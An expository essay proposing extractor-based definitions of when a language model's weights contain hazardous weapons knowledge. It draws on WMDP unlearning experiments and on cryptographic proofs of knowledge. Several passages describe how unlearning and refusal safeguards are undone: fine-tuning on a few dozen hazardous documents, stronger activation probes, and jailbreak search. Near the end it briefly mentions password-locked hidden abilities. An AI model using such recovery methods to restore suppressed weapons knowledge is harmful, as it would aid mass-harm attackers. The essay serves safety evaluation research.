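# Extractor-based definitions of when a model possesses hazardous knowledge

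## What it could mean for model weights to contain hazardous knowledge

An extractor-based definition of hazardous knowledge is a proposed way to decide whether an AI model possesses facts or skills that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The idea comes from cryptography, where a machine counts as knowing something if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can compute it when given the machine. Here the machine is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment.

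A model keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set the weights by pretraining, which means running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. They usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on a comparatively small amount of data, for instance to make it hold a conversation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes layer by layer as it produces a reply, change with each prompt. To find out what a model knows about anthrax, for example, an investigator has to run some procedure on it and interpret the result, because the weights contain no readable entry on the subject. Different procedures can give different answers about the same model.

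### One model and three verdicts

Those answers can differ widely for the same model, as they do for Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable chat model with seven billion weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity through unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or no longer shows it. On hazardous text, their training method shifts the activations at a chosen layer in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the topic. On Wikipedia text, it penalises any change in the activations from their original values. They then tested the model with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad test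 of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Anyone who judged the model by its answers to these questions would conclude that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

A model might hold an answer that never reaches its output, so Li and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations. After training on half of the questions, the probes scored barely above chance on the other half at every layer. But whether a probe finds an answer depends on the probe. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a more powerful one that writes a free-text answer from the activations at a given layer instead of picking one of four letters. They applied it to Zephyr after treatment with RMU, a simplified version of the same unlearning method, and recovered substantial hazardous content that the simpler probes had missed.

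The least reassuring results come from fine-tuning. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost cybersecurity score. (They used Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, because Zephyr's chat training made it awkward to fine-tune on raw text.) Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested a small amount of fine-tuning. They applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned the result on 50 documents from the hazardous corpus, five times over. Accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

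Which of these verdicts settles whether the weights contain the knowledge depends partly on who will have access to the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the public only send prompts and receive text, most of the danger lies in what prompts can get the model to say. If the developer instead publishes the weights for download, anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to modify the defining challenge of open-weight safety. A wrong answer to a prompt is then only weak evidence that the weights lack the knowledge, since a user can train the model further.

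Yet fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model as well as bring out what is already there. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a paper on memorised text, describes a small test model edited so that it stopped producing a planted secret, though a probe still read the secret perfectly. Training directly on the secret restored it within three steps wherever the edit had been made, and in a single step for one kind of edit, but that training data contained the secret. When the fine-tuning data came from the same domain and left the secret out, the edited model failed to produce it in fifty steps.

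A fair test therefore needs a comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that handle both images and text, counts fine-tuning as evidence of leftover knowledge only if the unlearned model recovers faster than a reference model that was trained without the target material and gets an identical budget. High accuracy after unlimited retraining is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues give a rough idea of how such a reference model behaves in biology. They pretrained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material on dangerous biology, then fine-tuned them on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The models remained substantially resistant to learning it. By comparison, a 27-point gain from 50 documents looks much more like recovering knowledge than teaching it, although the two experiments used different models, so the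 comparison is loose.

### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

A model can refuse to answer a question and still contain the answer. Most developers use refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on examples of harmful requests being refused. This changes what O'Brien and colleagues call a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way, but it can leave the underlying information in the weights. Users who find a wording that gets past the refusal, known as a jailbreak, can then get the information. Unlearning is meant to remove the information itself, and filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from acquiring it.

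Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B, a larger model. The search succeeded against the ordinary version in fewer than 50 steps, but had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They tried only one question from each of two subjects, so the result is suggestive at best, but it does suggest that unlearning does more than make the model refuse. They also found that fine-tuning brings the score back. An unlearned model can evidently be harder to jailbreak than a refusing one and still be easy for anyone with the weights to restore.

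### The WMDP benchmark

The multiple-choice questions in these experiments come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, and that figure still circulates, but the current number is 3,668, according to both the published version of their paper and Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a UK government library of model tests. In April 2024 the team removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare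 a new unlearning method with RMU.

The questions are proxies because a public list of questions and answers about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it, or closely related topics. For example, published research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new viruses. To test this proxy, they used 122 biology questions that they had withheld from the public set as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy for biology, but they report no such check for the other two subjects.

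A score near 25% means that the model does no better than someone choosing letters at random. If a model knew a fraction *k* of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, its expected score *s* would be

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

By this calculation, Zephyr knew about 54% of the biology answers before unlearning and about 6% afterwards. The calculation assumes that a model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer, which is doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a test-taker who did this without knowing any biology would appear to know 28% of the answers. They responded by discarding every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

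Low scores are also hard to interpret. The standard scoring method takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model can't avoid a question by refusing to answer. But a model can score near chance (25%) because it lacks the knowledge, because the knowledge is suppressed in a way that fine-tuning can undo, or because the model is damaged. Ataee and Triantafillou found that several unlearning methods reached chance on the hazardous questions by ruining the model's performance on everything else. A score far below 25% would show that the model still has some information about the right answers, since it would need that to avoid them so reliably. The question format can also affect the result, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that turning the WMDP questions into different tasks can lead to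 drastically different conclusions about how well an unlearning method worked.

### Facts and skills

Hazardous knowledge includes both facts and skills, which require different tests. A fact is something a model can state and a grader can check against an answer key. A single correct answer is strong evidence that the model has the fact, if luck and the wording of the question cannot explain it. A skill is something a model can do in cases it has not met before, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar program or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Showing that a model has a skill requires many new tasks, each of which can usually be done acceptably in more than one way.

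WMDP tests factual knowledge more than skill. O'Brien and colleagues say that its biology section measures factual knowledge related to biological risk rather than the capability to cause harm, which may also require using tools or interpreting images. Li and colleagues add that a model that has memorised a concept may do as well on a question as one that understands it. The cybersecurity section comes closer to testing skill, since 1,090 of its 2,225 questions in the first release required the model to interpret low-level code, program functions or captured network traffic.

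This is why Li and colleagues read high and low scores differently. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, whereas one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Results from the filtered models weaken the inference from a low score. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further biology questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, the filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still use them, so a search tool could supply what was missing from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone able to give a model the right passage could simply read it. That reply works better for a single fact than for a long task, where the hard part is knowing what to do with a hundred passages.

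### Who needs a definition, and which ones are on offer

A developer who claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model needs to define what it means for the weights to contain it, because "removed" can mean several things. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create WMDP, claimed in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning takes hazardous knowledge out of the model "altogether", whereas existing safeguards merely suppress it. The announcement based this claim on scores near chance and failed jailbreaks, but the claim was too strong if the test is whether fine-tuning can recover the knowledge.

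Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has one, because the evidence consists of failed attempts, and someone else might try harder. Developers have sometimes declined to make the claim. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it "could not rule out" (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues) that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training who wanted to make such weapons.

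A regulator needs a yes-or-no criterion. Li and colleagues suggest that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger closer examination, for instance by biosecurity experts. That is a sensible first screen, but if a score below the threshold were enough to clear a model, the unlearned Zephyr would pass. If the developer then published the weights, a few dozen documents might be enough to bring a model of that kind back above the threshold.

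Definitions of when a model has a piece of knowledge fall into three families. Under a behavioural definition, a model has the knowledge if its outputs show it under suitable prompts. Under a probing definition, it has the knowledge if a probe can read it out of the model's activations better than the same probe can from those of a suitable control model. Under an extractor-based definition, it has the knowledge if some procedure, with stated access to the model and a stated budget of compute, data, money, time and expertise, can output the knowledge clearly more often than the same procedure can with a control model that lacks it. Prompting is then an extractor that may use only the model's outputs, probing is one that may use only its activations, and fine-tuning is one that may change its weights.

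## How cryptography defines what a machine knows

Extractors come from the study of proofs of knowledge, a branch of cryptography that began in the 1980s and deals with how someone can show that they hold a secret without giving it away. A user logging in to a remote computer might have a private key, which nobody else knows, and a public key computed from it, which everyone can see. In many systems every possible public key has a matching private key, so she can't identify herself by proving that one exists for hers. The statement would be true no matter who made it. Lindell's lecture slides, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*, give the more everyday example of a shortest path from A to B, which certainly exists even if you don't know it.

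A proof of knowledge has to show that a prover knows a solution to a problem, not only that a solution exists. Cryptographers treat the prover and the verifier as machines that exchange messages. Both can see the problem, and the prover claims to know a solution, called a witness, such as the private key that matches a given public key. The verifier sends the prover questions, checks the replies, and accepts or rejects the claim.

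### Knowing as being able to compute

A machine's program may use a witness in every calculation and never print it, so it isn't obvious what it means for the machine to know the witness. In the 1985 paper that introduced the idea of a proof of knowledge, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested counting the machine as knowing whatever someone could efficiently compute with access to the machine. "Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

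The 1985 paper left the notion informal. Other researchers tried to formalise it, and cryptographers now commonly use the version in Bellare and Goldreich's *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992).

Lindell's slides build up to that version through some failed attempts. A student knows the material if she can output it, and a teacher approximates this by setting a test. By analogy, a machine might know a witness if some other machine can output it, but this fails because the two machines may be unrelated. A better attempt uses a single, general-purpose extractor that interacts with the machine. But this extractor might already know the witness, and nothing yet connects its success to how well the machine does on the test. The next version therefore requires the extractor to succeed whenever the prover convinces the verifier, for any problem and any prover. The final version adds an allowance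 for lucky guesses.

### Extracting a secret from Schnorr's protocol

A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how an extractor works, and small numbers are enough to follow it. All calculations are modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1. Exponents therefore matter only modulo 11. The prover's secret is 7, and its public value is 13, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. To prove that it knows the secret, the prover exchanges three messages with the verifier:

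1. The prover picks a random number, here 3, and sends 2³ = 8. This is its commitment.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, here 2.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret, adds its random number and sends the result: 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.

The verifier then checks that 2 raised to the response equals the commitment times the public value raised to the challenge, modulo 23. Here 2⁶ = 64 and 8 × 13² = 1,352 both leave a remainder of 18, so the verifier accepts. The random number keeps the response from revealing the secret.

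Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, in *Complete Knowledge*, describe how an extractor gets the secret out of a prover in protocols of this type. It runs the prover until the commitment 8 arrives, sends the challenge 2 and receives 6. Then it rewinds the prover, returning it to its exact state just after it sent the commitment, and sends the challenge 5 instead. The prover still has 3 as its random number, so it replies with 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. If *r* is the random number and *w* the secret, the extractor now has two equations modulo 11:

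6 = *r* + 2*w* and 5 = *r* + 5*w*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 = −3*w*, and −3 is the same as 8 modulo 11, so 8*w* = 1. The solution is *w* = 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 = 5 × 11 + 1.

The verifier can't rewind the prover. In the real protocol it gets one challenge per commitment, and the prover picks a new random number for each run. If the verifier could rewind the prover, it would learn the secret at the first login and could impersonate the user from then on. A proof of knowledge can show that someone has a secret without revealing it because the extractor has a power that the verifier lacks. In a later paper, *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich note that the extractor's questions don't have to fit any conversation that a real verifier could hold. Usually nobody runs the extractor, because the mathematical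 argument only requires that it exists.

A prover that doesn't know the secret will still pass occasionally by guessing the challenge. Suppose it guesses 2. It picks a response first, say 6, and then computes the commitment that fits, which is 2⁶ divided by 13², or 18 divided by 8 modulo 23. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3 here, so the commitment is 54, which reduces to 8. The prover sends 8 and, if the challenge is 2, replies with 6. This conversation is identical to the honest one. A single accepted conversation is therefore weak evidence that the prover knows the secret, since a prover without it can pass with probability 1/11. A prover that passes more often than that must be able to answer at least two challenges for some of its commitments, which is enough for the extractor to compute the secret.

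### Definition 3.1

Bellare and Goldreich's definition covers every protocol of this kind. Let *R* be a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *x* is a problem and *y* is a witness for it, and let *R*(*x*) be the set of all witnesses for *x*. (They assume that witnesses are not much longer than the problems they solve.) The verifier *V* is a fixed program that uses randomness and runs in polynomial time. When *V* interacts with a prover *P* on problem *x*, it accepts with probability *p*(*x*). The knowledge error κ(*x*) is a number between 0 and 1. *V* is a knowledge verifier for *R* with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions:

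- *Non-triviality.* There is a prover that makes *V* accept every time, on every problem that has a witness.
- *Validity.* There is a constant *c* > 0 and an extractor *K* such that the following holds for every prover *P* and every problem *x* that has a witness. If *p*(*x*) > κ(*x*), then *K*, given *x* and access to *P*, outputs a member of *R*(*x*) in an expected number of steps of at most

|*x*|ᶜ / (*p*(*x*) − κ(*x*)).

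Here |*x*| is the length of the problem, and the expected number of steps is an average over the random choices of both machines. "Access" means that *K* can give *P* any beginning of a conversation and get back *P*'s next message, any number of times, without seeing how *P* works inside. Cryptographers call this oracle access.

Bellare and Goldreich describe the knowledge error as the probability that the verifier might accept even though the prover does not know a witness. It is 1/11 in the Schnorr example. In one of their own examples, two networks are identical except for the labels on their points, and a witness is a relabelling that turns one into the other. The prover shuffles the labels of the first network and sends the result. The verifier then picks one of the two original networks at random, and the prover must show how to relabel it to get the shuffled network. A prover that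 does not know a witness can prepare for either request but not both, so the knowledge error is 1/2.

Under earlier definitions, a long series of rounds of this protocol could count as a proof, but a single round proved nothing. Bellare and Goldreich could measure how much a single round proves by its knowledge error, κ. They showed that running a protocol *m* times in a row reduces this error to essentially κᵐ, so 20 rounds reduce an error of 1/2 to about one in a million. For rounds run in parallel, they could prove this only for a special class of verifiers, though it included all those known at the time.

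Strictly speaking, Definition 3.1 defines a good test. A verifier qualifies if an extractor could get the witness from any prover that passes its test more often than κ. When the acceptance probability is κ or less, the definition guarantees nothing, or as Bellare and Goldreich put it in their later paper, "all bets are off". A machine that stores the witness but never answers a question has an acceptance probability of zero, so the definition doesn't settle whether it knows the witness. Bellare and Goldreich accept this limit because they wanted to capture the knowledge that a prover demonstrates in the interaction, not everything it has. This is a large gap for a language model trained to refuse, because it may have knowledge that it doesn't demonstrate.

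### One extractor for every prover

The validity condition requires one extractor, chosen first, that works for every prover and every problem. If people could choose the extractor after seeing the prover and the problem, they could always pick a program with the witness already written into it. Even a prover that sent only blank messages would then count as knowing the witness. An extractor that must work on every problem can't contain every witness.

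Bellare and Goldreich add that provers may contain private information, so a separate extractor for each prover would have little practical use. They would allow separate extractors if all provers were ordinary programs with nothing private added. Even then, the extractor would need access to the prover, because the prover's program might be too slow to copy into the extractor.

A fixed extractor can still do its own computation. In the Schnorr example, it could find 7 by trying all eleven exponents without consulting the prover, so its success would not be evidence of what the prover knew. Cryptographers avoid this problem by using numbers so large that nobody can find the secret from the public value alone, but facts that anyone could look up have no such protection. When the knowledge error is small enough, Bellare and Goldreich have the extractor run an exhaustive search alongside its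 questions to the prover, which lets them set the error to zero.

Under Definition 3.1, the extractor also has no access to the prover's private input or its record of random choices. An earlier definition by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had allowed both. If the private input contains the witness, an extractor with access to it can copy the witness, whatever the prover did in the conversation. Bellare and Goldreich found this conceptually disturbing, though they agreed that it was justified in several applications, including those in the earlier paper. Their own extractor gets only the public problem and the prover's replies, which is much less than an investigator has with access to a model's weights.

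### Why weak provers count

Earlier definitions required the extractor to work only for provers with a "non-negligible" success rate, meaning a rate of at least 1/*n*ᶜ for some fixed *c* and all sufficiently large problem lengths *n*. Researchers assumed they could ignore other provers. But a rate is "negligible" only if it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every *c*, and some rates are neither negligible nor non-negligible.

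Bellare and Goldreich construct a prover whose success rate on a problem of length *n* is 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* depends on the problem and takes every whole-number value infinitely often as the problems get longer. For problems of length 100, the prover would succeed once in 100 attempts if *k* were 1 and once in a million if *k* were 3. For any fixed *c*, its success rate settles neither above nor below 1/*n*ᶜ. The earlier definitions don't guarantee an extractor that works for this prover on all its problems.

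The gap causes problems when a proof of knowledge is one part of a larger protocol. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he first convinces her that he already has it. Bob should then learn nothing new from her. Proving this requires an extractor that can get the solution from Bob whenever he convinces her, even if he rarely succeeds. Some cryptographers had proposed an encryption scheme with the same structure, in which a decryption module returns a message only to someone who appears to know it already. Bellare and Goldreich say that the scheme was secure but that its proof was invalid, because it relied on a definition that ignored provers who rarely succeed.

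### Why the cost depends on success

Definition 3.1 removes the threshold between strong and weak provers and lets the extractor work longer on the weak ones. Suppose the knowledge error is 0.25, as for blind guessing on a four-option question. The basic cost |*x*|ᶜ is then multiplied by the following factors:

| Acceptance probability *p* | Excess over the error, *p* − 0.25 | Cost factor, 1/(*p* − 0.25) |
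|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | about 1.5 |

The extractor must still recover the witness from a prover that barely does better than guessing, but it may take up to 20 times the basic number of steps at *p* = 0.30, compared with about 1.5 times at *p* = 0.90. An extractor may well be faster than these limits.

Bellare and Goldreich prove that the validity condition is equivalent to one in which the extractor always runs in expected polynomial time and may give up, but must succeed with probability at least *p* − κ. At *p* = 0.30 it would succeed in at least 5% of runs, so repeating it until it worked would take at most 20 runs on average. Lindell points out that this repetition requires a reliable way to check each candidate witness, because otherwise nobody would know when to stop.

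Alice's case shows why the extractor's running time should rise in inverse proportion to Bob's chance of success. To show that Alice reveals nothing, a cryptographer describes a procedure by which Bob could have produced the whole conversation without her. The procedure needs the extractor only when Bob's proof succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. With a knowledge error of zero, each extraction takes at most |*x*|ᶜ/*p* steps on average, so the average over all conversations is at most *p* × |*x*|ᶜ/*p* = |*x*|ᶜ. If Bob succeeds once in a million attempts, the extraction may take a million times as many steps, but the procedure needs it only once in a million conversations.

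The definition limits only the average number of steps, so it allows some very long runs. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps that happens with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰ adds just one step to the average, but it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Goldreich writes in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* that this reliance on averages had bothered him for years. He proposes a stricter version in which the extractor has a fixed polynomial time limit and must almost always succeed within it, provided that the prover passes more often than some negligible rate. This is closer to the position of anyone with a fixed amount of computing time. Not every ordinary proof of knowledge is known to satisfy the stricter version, and Goldreich cites later work as partial evidence that some do not.

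The time extraction takes also depends on how the extractor divides its effort. Bellare and Goldreich consider a prover whose random choices put it into one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always convinces the verifier, and in the other it does so with probability 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is again the length of the problem. The prover succeeds more than half the time overall, so extraction should be fast. But an extractor that sticks with whichever state it first meets may need around 2ⁿ steps in half of all cases. The extractor can avoid this by cutting each attempt short and restarting the prover with fresh random choices. If it doesn't know how the prover's success varies, it can run many such searches in parallel with different cut-off times.

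### What extraction costs the prover

Under Definition 3.1, a message from the prover counts as one step for the extractor, however long the prover takes to compute it. Bellare and Goldreich consider this an advantage because it lets them talk about the knowledge of machines with unlimited computing power, which others had called meaningless. But what a prover "can compute" under this definition may have little to do with what it could compute in practice. If a prover needs a day for each message and the extractor needs a million messages, the extraction takes more than 2,700 years.

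Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, objected that existing definitions focused mainly on the verifier rather than the prover. Their definition requires that a prover be able to extract the witness in time comparable to the time it takes to give a proof. A prover that can convince the verifier in an hour should be able to write down the witness in about an hour. This definition is strictly stronger than the earlier ones. It also applies meaningfully to a single prover, which is the relevant case when the machine is a particular language model.

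Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, argues that even Halevi and Micali's requirement is too loose, because it compares the extraction time with the prover's average running time. A prover might take *n* steps in 99% of conversations and *n*⁵⁰ steps in the rest. For *n* = 10, it usually finishes in 10 steps, but its average is about 10⁴⁸. An extraction of about 10⁴⁸ steps would then satisfy the requirement, although the prover almost never runs for that long. Pass therefore compares the two times for each conversation. If the prover took *t* steps to convince the verifier in a particular conversation, it must be able to compute the witness in about the same time, say 2*t* steps.

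The definitions differ on how much computation an extraction may take and still count as evidence of what the machine already had. Bellare and Goldreich allow any polynomial amount, adjusted for the prover's success rate, while Pass allows hardly more than the machine itself used. A witness that takes much more computation to recover could therefore count as known under Bellare and Goldreich's Definition 3.1 but fail Pass's test.

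### Which machine has the secret

All these definitions treat the prover as a single machine, even if it consists of several parts with different owners. Kelkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a voter, Alice, who wants to sell her vote. She generates her voting key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. The environment will sign a ballot only for the briber's chosen candidate. Alice and the protected hardware can together pass an ordinary proof of knowledge, because the extractor has access to both as one system. But Alice has never seen the key and can't use it to vote for anyone else, so the briber can rely on her promise. Two people could do something similar by splitting a key between them and using multi-party computation, which lets them compute with it jointly without revealing their shares to each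 other.

Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) responded with individual cryptography. They call an algorithm individual if every way of implementing it leaves some single user with full knowledge of the secrets it uses. A proof of individual knowledge therefore has to show that one machine has the whole message. It isn't enough that a group could reconstruct the message by pooling its parts, although such a group has knowledge in Bellare and Goldreich's sense. When a language model answers with the help of a search tool, the same question comes up of whether the model has the knowledge itself or only the combined system does.

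To test for individual knowledge, the verifier gives the prover a limited time to do a large computation on the secret (Lizurej, 2024, *On Security of Systems Built on Blockchains*). A single machine with the whole secret can finish in time, but a group that keeps the secret split or hidden is supposed to be too slow, because those methods add a lot of work to every step.

Kelkar and colleagues use a similar idea for a property they call complete knowledge, which means being able to use a secret without restriction. In one version, the prover has to solve a computational puzzle so quickly that it needs a specialised chip of the kind used to mine cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted input, so solving the puzzle very probably requires sending the chip enough information for anyone watching the connection to work out the secret. The extractor is an eavesdropper that someone could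 really install, and it can recover the secret without being able to rewind the prover.

Tests of this kind rely on the timed computation having no shortcut. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) describes one. The computation usually consists of a huge number of calls to a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, random-looking string. Some of the security arguments assume that nobody can begin a call without the entire message. But real hash functions process a long message piece by piece, so a prover can do part of the calculation in advance. The paper uses this to construct practical attacks on Kelkar and colleagues' scheme and an older one by Andrew Miller and colleagues, in which a prover passes the test although no single machine has the whole secret. It also proposes modified versions of the schemes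 that don't depend on the faulty assumption.

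## Writing the definition for model weights

A cryptographer can use Definition 3.1 to judge whether a test is good, but someone deciding whether to publish a language model needs to judge the model itself. No published paper appears to give a full extractor-based definition for that purpose. The definition below combines parts from cryptography with parts from research on testing models. This combination is a proposal that neither field has adopted.

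### A working definition

The target relation *R* is a set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a question and *y* is a correct answer. For factual knowledge, *x* might be an exam question. For a skill, *x* might be a program with a hidden flaw and *y* any accurate description of the flaw, so one question can have many correct answers.

An extractor *E* takes a question, interacts with the model *M*, and returns an answer. Its access level determines whether it may use prompts and outputs, activations, or the weights. Its budget limits the compute, data, money, time and expertise that go into it. Its advice is any information about the target that it has before interacting with the model, such as a textbook or a set of documents for fine-tuning.

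Let *s*(*E*, *M*) be the probability that *E*, working with *M*, correctly answers a question drawn at random from *R*. The baseline is *s*(*E*, *M*₀), the success of the same extractor with a control model *M*₀ that lacks the knowledge. (Finding a suitable control model is a problem of its own.) Model *M* possesses knowledge of *R*, at a given access level, budget and advice, if some extractor within those limits has a margin of at least δ:

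*s*(*E*, *M*) − *s*(*E*, *M*₀) ≥ δ.

Suppose an evaluator sets the required margin, δ, at 20 percentage points and writes 1,000 new biology questions. The best extractor that uses only prompts scores 33% with the model and 31% with the control model, a margin of 2 points. An extractor that may also fine-tune on 50 documents scores 62% with the model and 35% with the control model, a margin of 27 points. The control score rose by 4 points because the control model learned something from the documents. Under the definition, the model possesses the knowledge when the extractor may fine-tune on 50 documents, but not when it may only use prompts. The two verdicts are consistent because each specifies what the extractor may do.

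Most parts of the cryptographic definition have a counterpart here:

| Definition 3.1 | Working definition for weights |
|---|---|
| Problem and witness | Question and correct answer |
| Every possible prover | One particular model |
| Replies from a prover that the extractor can rewind | Access level |
| Expected polynomial time, adjusted for the prover's success | Fixed budget |
| The public problem as the extractor's only input | The question and the declared advice |
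| Every problem that has a witness | A question drawn at random |
| Knowledge error | Baseline |
| The prover's success in the verifier's test | No counterpart |

The last row is the biggest change. In cryptography, the prover passes a test, and the extractor is part of the argument that passing demonstrates knowledge. Here the investigator runs the extractor, and the test is whether it succeeds. This is practical because a model is a file, so an investigator with the weights can restart it from the same state as often as the budget allows. The change also extends the definition to models that refuse to answer, for which Definition 3.1 guarantees nothing.

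The margin has a precedent in research on memorised text. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier notion called counterfactual memorisation. It is the average score on a text for models whose training data included it, minus the average score for models whose training data did not. They consider it impractical for legal use because it requires retraining many models.

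Budgets and thresholds also have precedents. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a "knowledge extraction game" in which an adversary has a fixed number of queries and wins if its advantage exceeds a set threshold. The adversary's goal, though, is to copy a company's model. Two other papers use extractors in the cryptographic sense, and in both the secret is again the model. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a company publishes a short fingerprint of its model and later proves that its answers came from that model, and the extractor recovers the model from behind the fingerprint. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) does something similar for certificates about a model's properties. None of these papers defines what a model knows about the world.

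### What does not carry over

The guarantee in Bellare and Goldreich is a property of a verifier and covers every prover, including those not yet built. The working definition instead fixes the model and varies the extractor. An extractor that recovers knowledge from one unlearned model may recover nothing from another that has just as much. Halevi and Micali's definition applies to a single prover, but it still relies on a mathematical proof about how that prover behaves.

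Nobody has such a proof for a language model. *FlashProve-Next* shows that its extractor fails with probability below 1 in 2⁸⁶, assuming an idealised hash function. An investigator of hazardous knowledge has only two success rates measured on a sample of questions. With 100 questions and success rates near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 2 points, so a measured margin of 3 points would still be weak evidence of a real difference. Adding questions also can't rule out that an untried extractor might work, for example on a model whose developer has locked an ability behind a password.

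The word "efficient" also loses its meaning. In cryptography it describes how the number of steps grows as problems get longer. A single model has one size, and any procedure applied to it takes some fixed number of steps, so even retraining it from scratch would count as efficient. Bellare and Goldreich also sketch a version for provers with limited computing power, but its guarantee starts only above some problem length that depends on the prover, and every question in a benchmark could be shorter than that. The budget therefore has to be stated in ordinary units, such as 100 hours on a specified chip, $10,000 and two weeks of a biologist's time. Whoever sets it has to decide which attackers to worry about.

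Evaluators have no easy, safe way to check many hazardous skills. For the relations that Bellare and Goldreich consider most important, a computer can quickly check whether a witness is correct, but checking a proposed method for making a pathogen more transmissible would take a laboratory, months of work and an experiment that nobody should do. Evaluators have to use answer keys, expert graders and harmless substitute tasks instead. Errors in this grading add to the uncertainty in the margin.

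Attackers also need to check answers. Suppose a model gives a correct answer one time in 20. Someone who can test each answer has about a 95% chance of finding a correct one in 60 independent attempts. Without a test, they would have about three correct answers among the 60 and not know which ones they were. An attacker can often test a cyberattack on a copy of the target system, but has no comparably easy test for most work in biology. A 5% success rate is therefore more worrying in cybersecurity, and the required margin there should be lower. Alternatively, an evaluator could give the extractor the checker an attacker would have and count its use against the extractor's budget.

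### The constant-program problem

Bellare and Goldreich required their extractor to work on every problem so that it couldn't contain the answers. This requirement doesn't help when the target is a single number, such as the temperature at which a certain reaction works, because there is always a short program that prints the number without using the model, even if no one has written it.

Subtracting the baseline handles the simplest case, because the program prints the number just as reliably with the control model, so the margin is zero. But a slightly longer program could first check which model it has, by reading a single weight or prompting the model for its name, and print the number only for *M*. It would score 100% with *M* and 0% with the control model, although it got the number from neither model.

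*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discusses the same problem for hash functions. A collision is a pair of different messages that a hash function turns into the same output. If the outputs are *n* bits long, there are 2ⁿ of them but 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 possible messages of at most *n* bits, so some messages must collide. For SHA-1, a once-standard function with 160-bit outputs, two such messages would take up at most 40 bytes, so a tiny program that prints them exists. Cryptographers would like to say that no efficient program outputs a collision, but one exists for every hash function. They mean that nobody knows such a program, which seems to be a statement about people rather than mathematics.

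The traditional solution is to define security for a large family of hash functions. Someone draws one function at random after the attacker has fixed a program, and the program can't contain a collision for every member of the family. Rogaway finds this artificial for SHA-1, because the US standards agency published a single function and never said that it came from a family.

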